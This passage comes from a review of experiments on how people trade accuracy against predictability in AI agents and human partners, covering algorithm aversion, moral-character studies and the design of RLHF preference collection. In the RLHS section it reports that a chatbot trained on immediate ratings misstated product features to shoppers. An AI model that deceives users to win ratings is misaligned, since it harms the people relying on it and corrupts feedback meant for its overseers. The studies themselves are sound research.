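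Whether an update with new errors pays off depends on how long people keep using the system. The extra accuracy was worth about 0.2 cents a round, so a worker who accepts bad advice five times while learning the new pattern of errors needs 400 rounds to make up the loss, but only 75 remained in the experiment. Someone who used Marvin every day for a year would probably earn more with the update, unless its developers changed the pattern again every few weeks.

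Over 75 rounds, a familiar pattern of errors therefore added more to the team's earnings than five points of accuracy did, but over 1,000 rounds the extra accuracy could add more. The workers did not choose which update they got, so their results don't show whether they would have recognised the better one.

### Failing at easy tasks

AI systems often fail at tasks that people find easy while succeeding at ones they find hard. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether people will pay less for a tool that fails this way. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. This gave six versions, in which the number of errors and their location varied separately.

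Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The researchers picked a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bids are better evidence than a rating that costs nothing.

The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. People who had seen the tool fail at simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 for those who had seen it fail at complex ones. This difference was not significant (p = 0.16), although the researchers had expected failures at easy tasks to make the tool seem less predictable and therefore less appealing.

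Even accuracy had a small effect on the bids. Someone who cared only about average winnings would bid up to 45 cents for a 90% chance of the reward and 25 cents for a 50% chance, a difference of 20 cents. Participants' bids fell by only 6 cents. They had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so some may have doubted that they could get the reward even with a good tool.

At this rate, one cent corresponds to about seven points of accuracy. The researchers estimated the effect of failing at easy rather than hard tasks at about one cent, with a margin of error that includes both zero and the equivalent of roughly 20 points of accuracy. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out a moderate penalty for surprising errors.

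It also tested surprise more than predictability. A tool that fails only on the simplest diagrams is surprising, but after ten examples people can easily predict when it will fail next. Anthis and colleagues make a similar point. They propose that reliance depends both on how clearly people see what a tool can do and on whether this matches their expectations. Their example is the calculator, which is nothing like a person but which everyone knows how to use. To measure how much people value predictability, the experiment would have to compare its tools with one that fails equally often but in no pattern anyone can learn.

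### Steady errors and occasional perfection

Two tools can have the same average error but different patterns of error. One weather forecast might be wrong by one degree every day, while another is exactly right half the time and wrong by two degrees the other half. The first forecast's performance is easier to predict. But in nine studies with 4,820 participants, *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) found that people prefer the more variable kind of forecaster when everything else is equal.

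They explain this by *diminishing sensitivity* to error. Being wrong at all bothers people a lot, and being a little more wrong bothers them less. A simple formula for this, which Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, uses, is

$$P(e) = e^{\alpha}$$

where $e$ is the size of the error, $P$ is how bad it feels, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, an error of one degree has a penalty of 1 and an error of two degrees has a penalty of about 1.41. The steady forecast then has an average penalty of 1, but the variable one has an average of only 0.71, because half of its forecasts have no penalty at all.

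People will even accept worse average accuracy for a chance of being exactly right. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes experiments in which participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the task became more uncertain, the algorithm had less chance of a perfect forecast, and more people chose their own. Even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, they chose their own forecasts because they thought these were more likely to be exactly right. But relying on their own forecasts also left them in charge, so the choice wasn't only about the pattern of errors.

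A later experiment by Dietvorst gives a cleaner comparison. In it, 501 people predicted the output of a "number machine" that turned three numbers into one. They also saw the predictions of a statistical model. For half of the participants, the model was always off by one. For the others, it was right half the time and off by two the other half. Participants then chose whether to rely on the model or on themselves for a prediction that would earn them a dollar, minus ten cents for each unit of error. Both models would earn 90 cents on average, but 36% of people relied on the model that was always off by one and 51% on the variable one. Most of those who relied on themselves made a mistake, since only 11 of the 501 had done better than the model during practice.

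These results count against the idea that people always want to know what to expect. They are weaker evidence about the coordination explanation, because people knew the size of the steady model's error but couldn't tell whether it was one too high or one too low. If it had always been one too high, they could have subtracted one and been right every time, and many more of them might have wanted it.

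People will give up only so much accuracy for an occasional perfect answer. In another of Dietvorst's experiments, 92% of 504 people chose a model that was always off by one over a model that was exactly right in two of ten trials but off by four or eight in the rest. Both choices had the same expected pay, but the second model's average error was nearly five times as large.

People also gave up money in one experiment, but whether they gave up accuracy depends on how it is measured. Of 502 participants, 87% chose a model that was exactly right in six of nine practice trials but badly wrong in the other three. Based on those trials, it would earn them about $1.01 on average, and the alternative about $1.07. The bonus depended on squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily. By simple average error, the chosen model was more accurate, at 2.3 compared with 3.2.

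### Knowing how well one can predict

People can reward an agent for being predictable only if they notice that it is. Kandul, Micheli and colleagues (2023), in *Human control redressed*, tested whether people notice, using 119 students and a video game in which the player lands a spaceship between two flags. The students first played 30 rounds themselves and landed only about one time in ten. They then watched the first 50% to 75% of each of 40 recorded attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human player, and guessed whether each would succeed.

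The researchers kept competence constant by choosing recordings in which the AI and the human succeeded equally often. But the human players often steadied the ship above the flags and then brought it down, while the AI tended to land outside the flags and slide the ship across the ground into place.

Participants' guesses were about nine percentage points less accurate for the AI than for the human. Knowing which of the two was flying made no difference, so the AI's flying style, rather than the label "AI", seems to have confused them. Guessing "success" every time would have been right in 60% of cases, slightly more often than participants were right about the AI.

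Participants did not notice this gap. They estimated that they had guessed about as many landings correctly for the AI as for the human. Those who were better at the game thought they were also better at predicting, but they were not.

Kandul and colleagues did not ask which pilot people preferred, but their result matters for studies of such preferences. If people can't tell that they predict one agent nine points better than another, a preference between the two probably has some other source. The participants got no feedback between landings, though. People who work with an agent for weeks find out when they were wrong about it, as the workers did with Marvin.

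Accurate information about an agent's reliability isn't always best for the team, either. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) describes experiments by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which people answered questions, such as which art period a painting came from, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's advice. For about half of the participants, the researchers exaggerated the AI's confidence, for example from 70% to 80%. The AI gave the same answers, but people who saw the exaggerated figures were 2 to 6 percentage points more accurate in their final answers, depending on the task. The AI was better than the participants at these tasks, and they tended to ignore its advice when it sounded unsure. The same exaggeration would probably do harm if the AI were worse than its users.

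### Accuracy and a say in the decision

In a *conjoint* experiment, people choose between options described by a list of features, and researchers vary the features at random to work out how much each one affects the choice. Researchers can vary more properties this way than in a laboratory experiment with working agents. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) had 1,919 US job seekers each make eight choices between pairs of hiring systems that might evaluate them. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and differed in who made the decision and what applicants could do about it.

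| Change in the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 |
| A human decides, with help from AI, instead of AI alone | 27.2 |
| Applicants can have a human review a rejection | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
| The system explains its decision | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

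These job seekers valued having a human make the decision about as much as sparing one qualified applicant in five from a wrongful rejection. The value they placed on a right of appeal hardly changed between a 10% and a 30% error rate, although it should have risen if they wanted appeals only to correct mistakes. They may value having a say for its own sake. But Wang and colleagues point out that people may also trust an appeal less when a system makes many mistakes, which could cancel out the extra need for it.

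The researchers warn that the effects in the table are not rates at which people would trade one feature for another, so the table does not show that a right of appeal is worth 11 points of accuracy. Each effect is an average over people who may want different things and want them with different intensity. The same warning applies to the toolbar estimates. The choices were also hypothetical, and the descriptions did not mention the delay and effort that real appeals involve.

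The experiment did not include consistency as a feature. Applicants could learn how often a system made mistakes, but not whether it would give the same answer to the same application twice. The results therefore roughly estimate how much people value control and procedure, which they may want even when they can't predict a system's decisions.

### Why there is no general exchange rate

These experiments do not support any general figure for how much accuracy people will give up for predictability. In the toolbar experiment, 20 points of accuracy mattered more than a clear rule on most measures. In the Marvin experiment, 5 points of accuracy did not make up for new errors in the time available. When they guessed wrong, the toolbar's users wasted a glance and Marvin's users lost 16 cents, so there is no reason to expect the same trade-off in both.

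How much people value consistency also depends on the kind of consistency. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish between whether an agent succeeds at the same tasks each time, whether it takes similar steps, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. Someone who has to check an agent's work for legal compliance may care most about the steps, while someone on a fixed budget may care most about the cost.

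An agent that reliably succeeds at the same tasks can be much more useful than an equally accurate one whose failures vary. Suppose two agents each complete seven out of ten weekly tasks correctly. One always fails at the same three, while the other fails at a different three each week. Once users learn which three tasks the first agent fails, they can do those themselves and leave it the other seven. With the second agent, they have to check all ten. If checking a task takes almost as long as doing it, the second agent saves them little work, and they might reasonably prefer an agent that completes only five tasks but always the same five.

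## Psychological studies of predictability, control and moral character

Someone who knows which tasks an agent will get right has a practical reason to prefer it. To find out whether people also value predictability for its own sake, researchers need to study people who have nothing to gain from it. Moral psychologists come close to this when they ask people to judge strangers in invented stories, because the readers don't have to work with the strangers and are in no danger from them.

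People reading about strangers think better of the predictable ones, even when those have done more wrong than the others. If people still prefer predictability when they can gain nothing from it, the simplest conclusion is that they value it for its own sake. Two findings from outside moral judgment strengthen this case. People find an even chance of an electric shock more stressful than a near-certain one, and they will give up money to make a decision themselves.

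### Killing one to save five

Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners*, asked people to judge characters who could sacrifice one person to save five. In one story, the character could push someone in front of a runaway trolley. Philosophers call pushing "utilitarian" because it produces the best result overall, and refusing "deontological" because it follows from a duty not to kill.

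*Moral impressions about people are influenced by perceptions of their predictability* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2021) reports on six studies with 1,988 US residents and 81 Dani people of Papua. Participants judged characters who made the sacrifice to be less predictable and less moral than those who refused. The Dani, who are unfamiliar with trolleys, instead heard about a falling tree through an interpreter who did not know the hypothesis. Their answers followed the same pattern. When the researchers made the sacrifice seem more predictable, participants no longer preferred the character who refused.

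Part of this could be that we like people who would act as we would. But Daily Nous' *Deontologists, Utilitarians, and Predictability* (2021) quotes the researchers as saying that predictability still made a difference after they controlled for what participants thought they would do themselves. The abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021) adds that the effects persisted after controls for similarity and for how typical the behaviour seemed.

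What participants meant by "predictable" is less clear. Their ratings of predictability correlated with how consistent, reliable, intelligible and methodical a character seemed. The studies measured this impression rather than how well anyone could foresee the character's next choice. A character who always saves the greatest number is easy to predict for anyone who knows his goal, but readers may not know whether he would one day sacrifice them. Turpin told Kara-Yakoubian that people may suspect that some offer could get such a person to break a deal or betray them, which is a worry about consequences.

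The preference isn't universal. Smith and Apicella (2022), in *Hadza hunter-gatherers are not deontologists*, gave three similar dilemmas to 134 Hadza in Tanzania, who showed no preference between the two kinds of character as partners. Among 249 US participants, those who thought the character should refuse strongly preferred the one who did. The Hadza result counts against Turpin and colleagues' suggestion that the preference is an evolved adaptation, at least if they mean one that appears in every society. It is weaker evidence about predictability, because the Hadza may have found both characters equally predictable.

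### A punch for no reason

The results of Walker and Turpin's other series of studies are harder to explain by a dislike of killing, because every character does something wrong. *Better the two devils you know, than the one you don't* (Walker, Turpin and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies with 2,646 participants. An early version, *Better the Devil you Know Than the Devil you Don’t*, describes two of the characters. Gerald punches a stranger for no reason and breaks his jaw. Richard breaks a man's jaw the same way, but to escape from a bank he has just robbed of $50,000. Participants thought Richard was more predictable and more moral, although he had committed an extra crime.

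In later studies in the series, people also thought worse of someone who did harm for an unintelligible reason than of someone whose reason the story left out, so not knowing the motive can't alone explain the result. The pattern held when participants watched the wrongdoing on video. In the last study, people thought worse of someone who did a wrong in an unusual way than of someone who did the same wrong in a common way.

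These participants were judging the person, not the act. *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* illustrates the difference with an experiment by Uhlmann and colleagues (2014). Most people would consider it more wrong to hit a coworker in anger than to mutter a racial slur, but they took the slur as stronger evidence of bad character. Walker's participants could similarly have believed that Richard did more wrong but that Gerald was the worse man. Someone who breaks a jaw with nothing to gain may enjoy hurting people, so the stories differ in apparent malice as well as in predictability.

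Predictable wrongdoers are also easier to avoid. Suppose that Gerald and Richard each punch ten people a year in a town of 1,000. Richard only punches people who block his way out of a bank, so anyone who steps aside is safe from him. Gerald picks his victims at random, so nobody can avoid him and everyone has a 1% chance of being punched each year. A sensible resident would rather live near Richard, even though both men punch the same number of people. Guan makes a similar point in *Friend or Foe*, that the person you misjudge may be the one who affects you most.

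One result in the early version supports this reading. Participants thought an attack for no reason did more harm, even though both victims had a broken jaw. They may have been counting harm they expected Gerald to do later. If so, the preference for Richard comes from a concern for safety, and predictability matters because it helps people know how to stay out of trouble.

### Choosing a partner

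Walker and colleagues believe that predictability matters because it reduces uncertainty about other people and helps us cooperate with those we can trust. If people judge strangers as possible partners, the qualities they favour should depend on what they want the partner for.

Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018), in *The costs of being consequentialist*, found that whether people prefer someone who puts family first depends on the role she would fill. They asked 192 people about a woman who had to choose between helping a family member and helping a larger number of strangers. In one version, she could spend a weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses after a flood. Participants rated the woman as more reliable when she helped her family than when she helped the strangers (5.99 out of 7 against 5.24). They also thought she would make a better friend (6.10 against 5.05)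 and a better spouse, but a worse political leader (4.53 against 5.13) and an equally good boss.

Someone who valued reliable people for their own sake should want them in every role, whereas someone choosing a partner might well want loyalty from a spouse and impartiality from a president. The evidence is indirect because the researchers measured reliability rather than predictability. People also preferred those who refused to sacrifice a life across a wider range of roles.

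People can also trust a partner less for being too rigid. In an earlier experiment by Everett and colleagues (2016), people placed less trust in someone who followed moral rules even when this did harm than in someone who would break a rule to respect others' wishes, although the rule-follower should have been easier to predict.

People often value goodwill over competence when choosing a partner. Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues (2022) cite studies of hunter-gatherers who favour generous hunters as partners, often over the most skilful ones. In economic games, many people prefer a partner who has behaved fairly to the one with the most money. These preferences don't show that people value predictability over competence, because a skilful hunter who never shares his meat is also perfectly predictable.

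### Honest critics and kind liars

Białek, who worked on the trolley and punching studies, later tested with Cantarero whether people object to inconsistency when it is kind. In *Selective (dis)honesty* (Cantarero and Białek, 2025), they told 296 participants about two cooks who had each made a bad dish. Kate took criticism well and Amy took it badly. Four people gave the cooks feedback, and participants rated each of the four from 1 to 7.

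| Feedback | Predictable | Trustworthy | Moral |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth to both cooks | 4.94 | 5.53 | 4.77 |
| False praise to both | 4.59 | 3.70 | 5.21 |
| The truth to Kate, false praise to Amy | 4.48 | 4.19 | 5.06 |
| False praise to Kate, the truth to Amy | 3.41 | 3.38 | 3.73 |

The honest critic was the most predictable and the most trusted, but participants judged both kind liars more moral. In a second study, people still preferred honest critics for themselves and for others, though they were more willing to pick a liar for someone who took criticism badly. Predictability seems to influence whom people trust and choose more than whom they consider moral.

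The last two rows give reason for caution about ratings of predictability. The two people follow equally simple rules, and anyone who knew the rules could say in advance what each person would tell the next cook. Yet participants rated one of them more than a point less predictable than the other. They seem to have used "predictable" partly to mean "sensible", which is closer to explicability. If so, some of the link between predictability and moral character in the other studies may come from participants understanding the word this way.

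### Shocks that may or may not come

Studies of stress avoid this problem because researchers can calculate how uncertain the next event is. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) had 45 people play a computer game with two kinds of rock. On each of 320 turns, the player saw a rock and guessed whether a snake was under it. Every snake came with a painful shock to the hand, whatever the player had guessed. The chance of a snake under each kind of rock changed every 26 to 38 turns, so players had to keep learning.

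From each person's guesses, the researchers estimated how likely that person thought a shock was. If this probability is $p$, the uncertainty about the next turn is

$$u = p(1-p)$$

Uncertainty is greatest, at 0.25, when the chance of a shock is 50%. It falls to 0.09 at 90% and to zero when a shock is certain. Players reported the most stress when uncertainty was highest, after the researchers accounted for the number of recent shocks. Their pupils also widened and their skin conductance rose as uncertainty increased.

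The researchers also considered uncertainty about the odds themselves and about how soon they would change. Neither predicted stress as well as uncertainty about the next event. If the same is true when people deal with agents, an agent that acts at random could go on bothering them even after they have learned exactly how random it is.

This is better evidence for a terminal value than the stories are, since players couldn't use a correct guess to avoid a shock. But they still had to guess, and guessing was hardest at 50%, where they also took longest to decide. Some of the stress may have come from that difficulty. Knowing that a shock is coming also lets a person brace for it.

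De Berker and colleagues think this stress under uncertainty may be useful. Players whose reported stress followed uncertainty more closely guessed better (r = 0.37), and the correlation was stronger for pupil size (r = 0.62, in 22 people). These correlations don't prove that stress helped, because people who understood the odds better might both guess better and feel stress that matched the uncertainty more closely. The experiment measured how people felt but didn't let them choose between certain and uncertain shocks, so it can't show what they would give up for certainty.

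*Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (2026) reports stronger responses to an uncertain stressor than to a standard test in which people hold a hand in cold water while someone watches. The two experiences also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of uncertainty.

### The price of deciding for oneself

Economists have a cleaner way to measure whether people value something beyond its results, although they have applied it to control rather than predictability. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had people play a game in which one player could choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let another player make both choices. More effort made the project more likely to succeed but cost money. The first player stated the minimum effort the other player would have to make for delegating to be worthwhile.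 At exactly that level, the first player should be indifferent between delegating and keeping control.

The researchers then turned the two options into lotteries with the same odds and payments but no decision attached, and measured how much the same players valued each one. Someone who cared only about money and risk would value them equally. On average, players valued the lottery that matched giving up the decision about 17% more than the one that matched keeping it. They had therefore demanded better prospects before letting someone else decide, and most put a positive value on deciding for themselves.

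This isolates the value players placed on control, beyond the consequences in the game. They faced a gamble with known odds whether they kept the decision or gave it up, so a wish for predictability can't easily explain the premium. The result agrees with the cooking game, in which people enjoyed themselves more when they chose a partner's settings, but merely seeing the settings did not significantly increase their enjoyment. Anyone who claims that people value predictability for its own sake therefore has to show that they weren't after control.

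### Wanting to be surprised

The unpredictable events discussed so far have all been unpleasant. Turpin acknowledged this limit when he spoke to Kara-Yakoubian, and asked whether a friend who gives presents spontaneously is worse than one who gives them on schedule. His studies were all about killing, so we can't answer his question from them.

Wilson, Centerbar and colleagues (2005) studied pleasant surprises in *The Pleasures of Uncertainty*. In one experiment, they handed people in a library a card with a dollar coin attached. Some cards seemed to explain the gift, while others left it more mysterious. A few minutes later, people who had received the more mysterious cards were in a better mood.

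People even seek out uncertainty when it may hurt. In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) left participants waiting in a room with pens, some of which gave a shock when clicked. People clicked more pens when they didn't know which ones would shock them than when they did. This is compatible with de Berker's result, though it looks like the opposite, because someone who finds uncertainty unpleasant has a reason to click the pen and end it. Both experiments fit a wish to find out, which gives people no reason to choose an agent they can already predict completely.

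The safety-proxy explanation predicts that a preference for predictability will appear under threat and fade when surprises are pleasant. This pattern would also fit the view that people value both predictability and novelty for their own sake, and that novelty outweighs predictability when nothing bad can happen. That view may be right, but it is difficult to test unless someone says beforehand which value will prevail in a given case.

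### Trust in artificial moral advisers

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested whether people trust consistent advisers even when they disagree with the advice. Their four studies had 2,604 participants. In the last study, 377 people in the UK read about an armed man who has planted explosives in an office. He will call off the explosion if James, an employee, kills a colleague. Participants then saw what four advisers recommended in this case and in two variations.

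| Adviser | James, to save 5 | Julie, to save 5 | James, to save about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always for killing | Kill | Kill | Kill |
| Always against | Don't kill | Don't kill | Don't kill |
| Responds to the numbers | Don't kill | Don't kill | Kill |
| Responds to the employee's sex | Don't kill | Kill | Don't kill |

Participants put the most trust in the adviser that always opposed killing. They agreed about as often with the one that responded to the numbers, but trusted it less. They may have been rewarding consistency, or the fact that the adviser never recommended killing anyone. The adviser that always favoured killing is a better test of consistency, because participants agreed with it least but still trusted it more than the one that changed its advice for Julie. Consistency therefore seems to have increased trust even when participants disagreed with the advice. However,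 an adviser that thinks women may kill and men may not is also plainly bad at moral reasoning, so competence could explain this result too.

Trust in the adviser who always favoured killing did not differ significantly from trust in the one whose advice changed with the numbers. People evidently did not treat every change of advice as a fault.

Participants gave these ratings before they learned that any of the advisers might be an AI. When the researchers asked which adviser was most likely to be an AI, 48.5% picked the one who always favoured killing. People's distrust of AI advisers therefore doesn't seem to come from expecting them to be erratic. In two earlier studies with about 1,000 people each, participants trusted an AI less than a human who gave the same advice, even though they expected the AI to give utilitarian advice.

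People trusted an adviser more when they found its advice less surprising. When they agreed with an AI, they were less confident that they would agree with it next time than when they agreed with a human. They may have wanted to predict whether the adviser would keep agreeing with them.

In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023), participants least expected a human to sacrifice one person for several, yet judged the sacrifice more moral when a human chose it than when a robot did. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of advice on military decisions, quotes participants who doubted a robot's moral authority even when its advice matched their own view. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, people found a warm chatbot more trustworthy when little was at stake, but in severe cases they credited a competent one with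 more moral agency.

Distrust doesn't always stop people from taking an AI's advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, found that people rated human advisers as more trustworthy but changed their minds just as much in response to an AI. In a second experiment, a chatbot first gave participants either good or irrelevant advice. This made no difference to how persuasive it was later, although it should have if people judged advisers mainly by how reliably they could expect good advice from them.

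Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, used real dilemmas from a newspaper's ethics column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% of participants preferred a human expert to an AI. Among those who read both answers and knew the source of each, 53.2% preferred the human's, and this fell to 46.3% when the researchers hid the sources. The first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful, so this difference may explain some of the drop from 72.6%. But much of the initial preference seems to have been a guess about quality, which people revised once they could read the answers.

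### Habits that outlive their use

The argument that people judge strangers by how safe they are or how good a partner they might make doesn't fully explain judgments of Gerald, who is fictional. He can't hurt the people who judge him, and they will never work with him, so they gain nothing by judging him. The argument must therefore also assume that people use a generally useful way of judging even when it doesn't benefit them.

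*In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* cites several psychologists who think that character judgment evolved to help people choose reliable partners. *Resource-rational contractualism* offers a similar account of moral rules. Working out what everybody would agree to in each encounter would take too long, so people use shortcuts, such as treating certain acts as wrong in themselves without thinking each time about the benefits of doing so.

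A taste for sweetness works the same way. It probably evolved because sweet foods are rich in energy, but a person who puts a calorie-free sweetener in their coffee wants the sweet taste, not energy. The reason people have a desire can therefore differ from what they now want. Predictability may have become attractive because it kept our ancestors safe and helped them cooperate, or because each of us learned as a child that unpredictable people cause trouble. Either way, people could now want it for itself, which would make it a terminal value in the sense used here.

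But a choice that no longer brings any benefit may be a routine the person has never had reason to drop, rather than an expression of desire. Animal researchers distinguish habit from desire with a test called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food, then make the food unappealing by pairing it with illness. A rat that was pressing to get the food will now press less, while one acting out of habit will press as much as before.

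Researchers could adapt this test to agents, using the matched lotteries of Bartling, Fehr and Herz. Participants would watch two agents deliver parcels. Each agent would earn them 10 cents a round, with the same odds of success. One would always take the same route, while the other would pick at random between routes of equal length. Participants would have no part in the work, no control over it and no reason to fear it. They would watch enough rounds to learn that the random agent doesn't reduce their pay. Then they would say how much of their pay they would give up to have the steady agent for the next 50 rounds.

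People who value predictability only for its results should offer nothing. Those who offer a cent a round might want predictability for itself, or they might habitually pick whatever is easier to follow. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers could let participants pay one cent to see the random agent's route just before it sets off, when it is too late to change anything. People who want to know what is coming should be interested in this preview, but a habit of choosing steady agents would give them no reason to buy it. Another group could watch an agent whose random choices are pleasant, such as which song it plays on arrival. If people paid to preview the routes but preferred not to know the song, they would want predictability only for some kinds of event.

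Repeating the choice over several weeks would help to identify a learned habit, which should weaken as people notice that they are giving something up for no benefit. An evolved preference might never weaken, however often it failed to help. Persistence would therefore show only that people no longer need gains in safety or cooperation to want predictability, not whether the preference began as a guide to either.

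## How the way of asking shapes the answer and the training of AI agents

If people paid real money for the steadier of two parcel agents, it would be hard to attribute their choice to how they were asked. Most studies instead ask for a rating or an unpaid choice, so the way of asking could still explain the result.

The way a study is designed can lead people to favour the more predictable of two agents, even if neither agent changes. Researchers show ten-second clips, ask for ratings before the task is finished, add "the agent was predictable" to a scale for teamwork, and pay everyone the same whatever they choose. They do so for ordinary reasons. For example, clips are quick to judge, and the final result may take hours to arrive. But each of these methods makes surprises more noticeable or results less important. Together, they could make a mild dislike of odd behaviour look like a willingness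 to give up competence.

### Judging before the result is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used kind of preference-based training. They tested what happens when raters judge an agent too early.

Each of the 200 participants shopped online for a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. They could learn about the features only by asking a chatbot. They decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product had the feature, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Half used a chatbot trained on ratings from the end of the conversation, and the others used one trained on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account.

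The researchers also scored how well each person's decision turned out. Buying a product without the feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored 1 if it was the cheapest available and less if the buyer overpaid.

| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
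| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they knew the result. In the study's examples, training on immediate ratings led a chatbot to say that products had features they lacked. A language model stood in for the human raters during training, so the experiment shows how people responded to the finished chatbots but not how real raters would have trained them.

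The two chatbots differed in honesty, and the experiment did not measure predictability. But it shows that agents can look equally good before the outcome and very different afterwards. If judges can't yet tell which agent did better, they may choose based on other things they notice, including whether the agent behaved as they expected. This can't explain every preference for a predictable partner, because people on the secret mission knew which missions had failed before they chose a robot, and Hanabi players saw their scores.

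### Judging a short clip

Engineers often train agents on choices between short clips of behaviour. The usual assumption is that people add up the reward that the agent earns in each clip and tend to choose the larger total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge how far the agent departs from the best actions available. They call this departure *regret*. When every action has a certain result, the regret of a clip is

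$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \left[R + V^*(s_n)\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward earned in the clip, and $V^*$ is the most reward that the agent could still earn from its position at the start ($s_0$) or the end ($s_n$).

For example, suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step and is six steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. It loses two points in both clips, so someone who only added up reward would have no preference. But the first clip leaves four steps to go and the second leaves eight, so the regret is 0 for the first and 4 for the second. Most people would presumably choose the first.

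Knox and colleagues first taught 50 people how a van earned and lost points on a grid of streets, including 50 points for reaching its destination and a loss of 50 for hitting a sheep. The participants then chose between pairs of clips, making 1,812 choices in total. The researchers scored each rule's predictions of these choices by their *loss*, which is lower for better predictions. Guessing scored 0.69, the reward rule 0.62 and the regret rule 0.57. The regret rule was the better description, but neither rule predicted individual choices very well. The regret rule gave people's actual choices a typical probability of roughly 57%, compared with 54% for the reward rule.

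An observer who expects efficiency and knows the best action will also predict that action, so people who judge by regret would often make the same choices as people who reward predictability. Knox and colleagues did not ask what people had expected the van to do, so their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Judges who don't know the best action may reward predictability over competence. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they lack expertise. A judge may then compare the agent's move with what she would have done herself and mark down a better move that she doesn't understand. Short clips could make this worse. Some of Fisac's participants were annoyed by odd opening moves that made the rest of the plan easy to follow, and someone who saw only a clip of the opening would miss that benefit.

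Engineers who misread how people judge clips can also train an agent to do the wrong thing. Suppose they assume that people add up reward, and all their clips are the same length. Adding two points to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so it doesn't change which clip people should choose. The engineers therefore can't tell from the choices whether the van loses a point per step or gains one. But a van that gains a point per step would do best to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret would rule out such mistakes. A follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret and engineers treat their judgments as reward.

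### Changing the screen and the question

In later experiments, described in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change which rule people follow. In the largest, with 124 people, one group saw each clip with its total reward, another saw each clip with its regret, and a third saw only the clips. The researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers, but people's choices still moved significantly towards the rule that matched the number they saw.

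Teaching people a rule also led them to follow it more closely, at least in the game they had practised. In a new game with a spaceship, participants trained to add up reward still followed their rule more closely than untrained people, but those trained to calculate regret did not, perhaps because learning to calculate it had tired them.

Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Three groups of nine people judged the same pairs of clips:

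- The comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
- A group asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved slightly but significantly towards the reward rule.
- A group asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move significantly towards the regret rule.

In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards the regret rule. The researchers had designed the question to encourage a different rule.

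The experiments with numbers on the screen are good evidence for the elicitation explanation. All participants had learned how the van earned points and saw the same kind of clips, but their choices changed with what the researchers displayed. The evidence about wording is weaker, and groups of nine are too small to rule out a moderate effect. None of these questions mentioned surprise or expectations, so a question that did might influence judgments of predictability more. A rating scale can also favour predictable agents if predictability counts towards the total, as it did in the teamwork rating in the larger Hanabi experiment.

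People may also be more likely to act on a dislike of surprise when a worse result doesn't reduce their pay. Researchers could test this by offering everyone the same two agents and tying pay to the result for only some of them, but they do not seem to have done so. Comparing existing studies can't isolate the effect of pay because the studies differ in other ways. The target-catching game paid a flat fee and Overcooked paid a bonus, but the games and the partners were also different.

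### What makes people correct a robot

Robots can also learn from people's corrections. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into matching holes. They could take hold of the arm and guide it if they thought it was going wrong. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn more if it succeeded. In fact, the robot did not learn, and everyone received the maximum payment.

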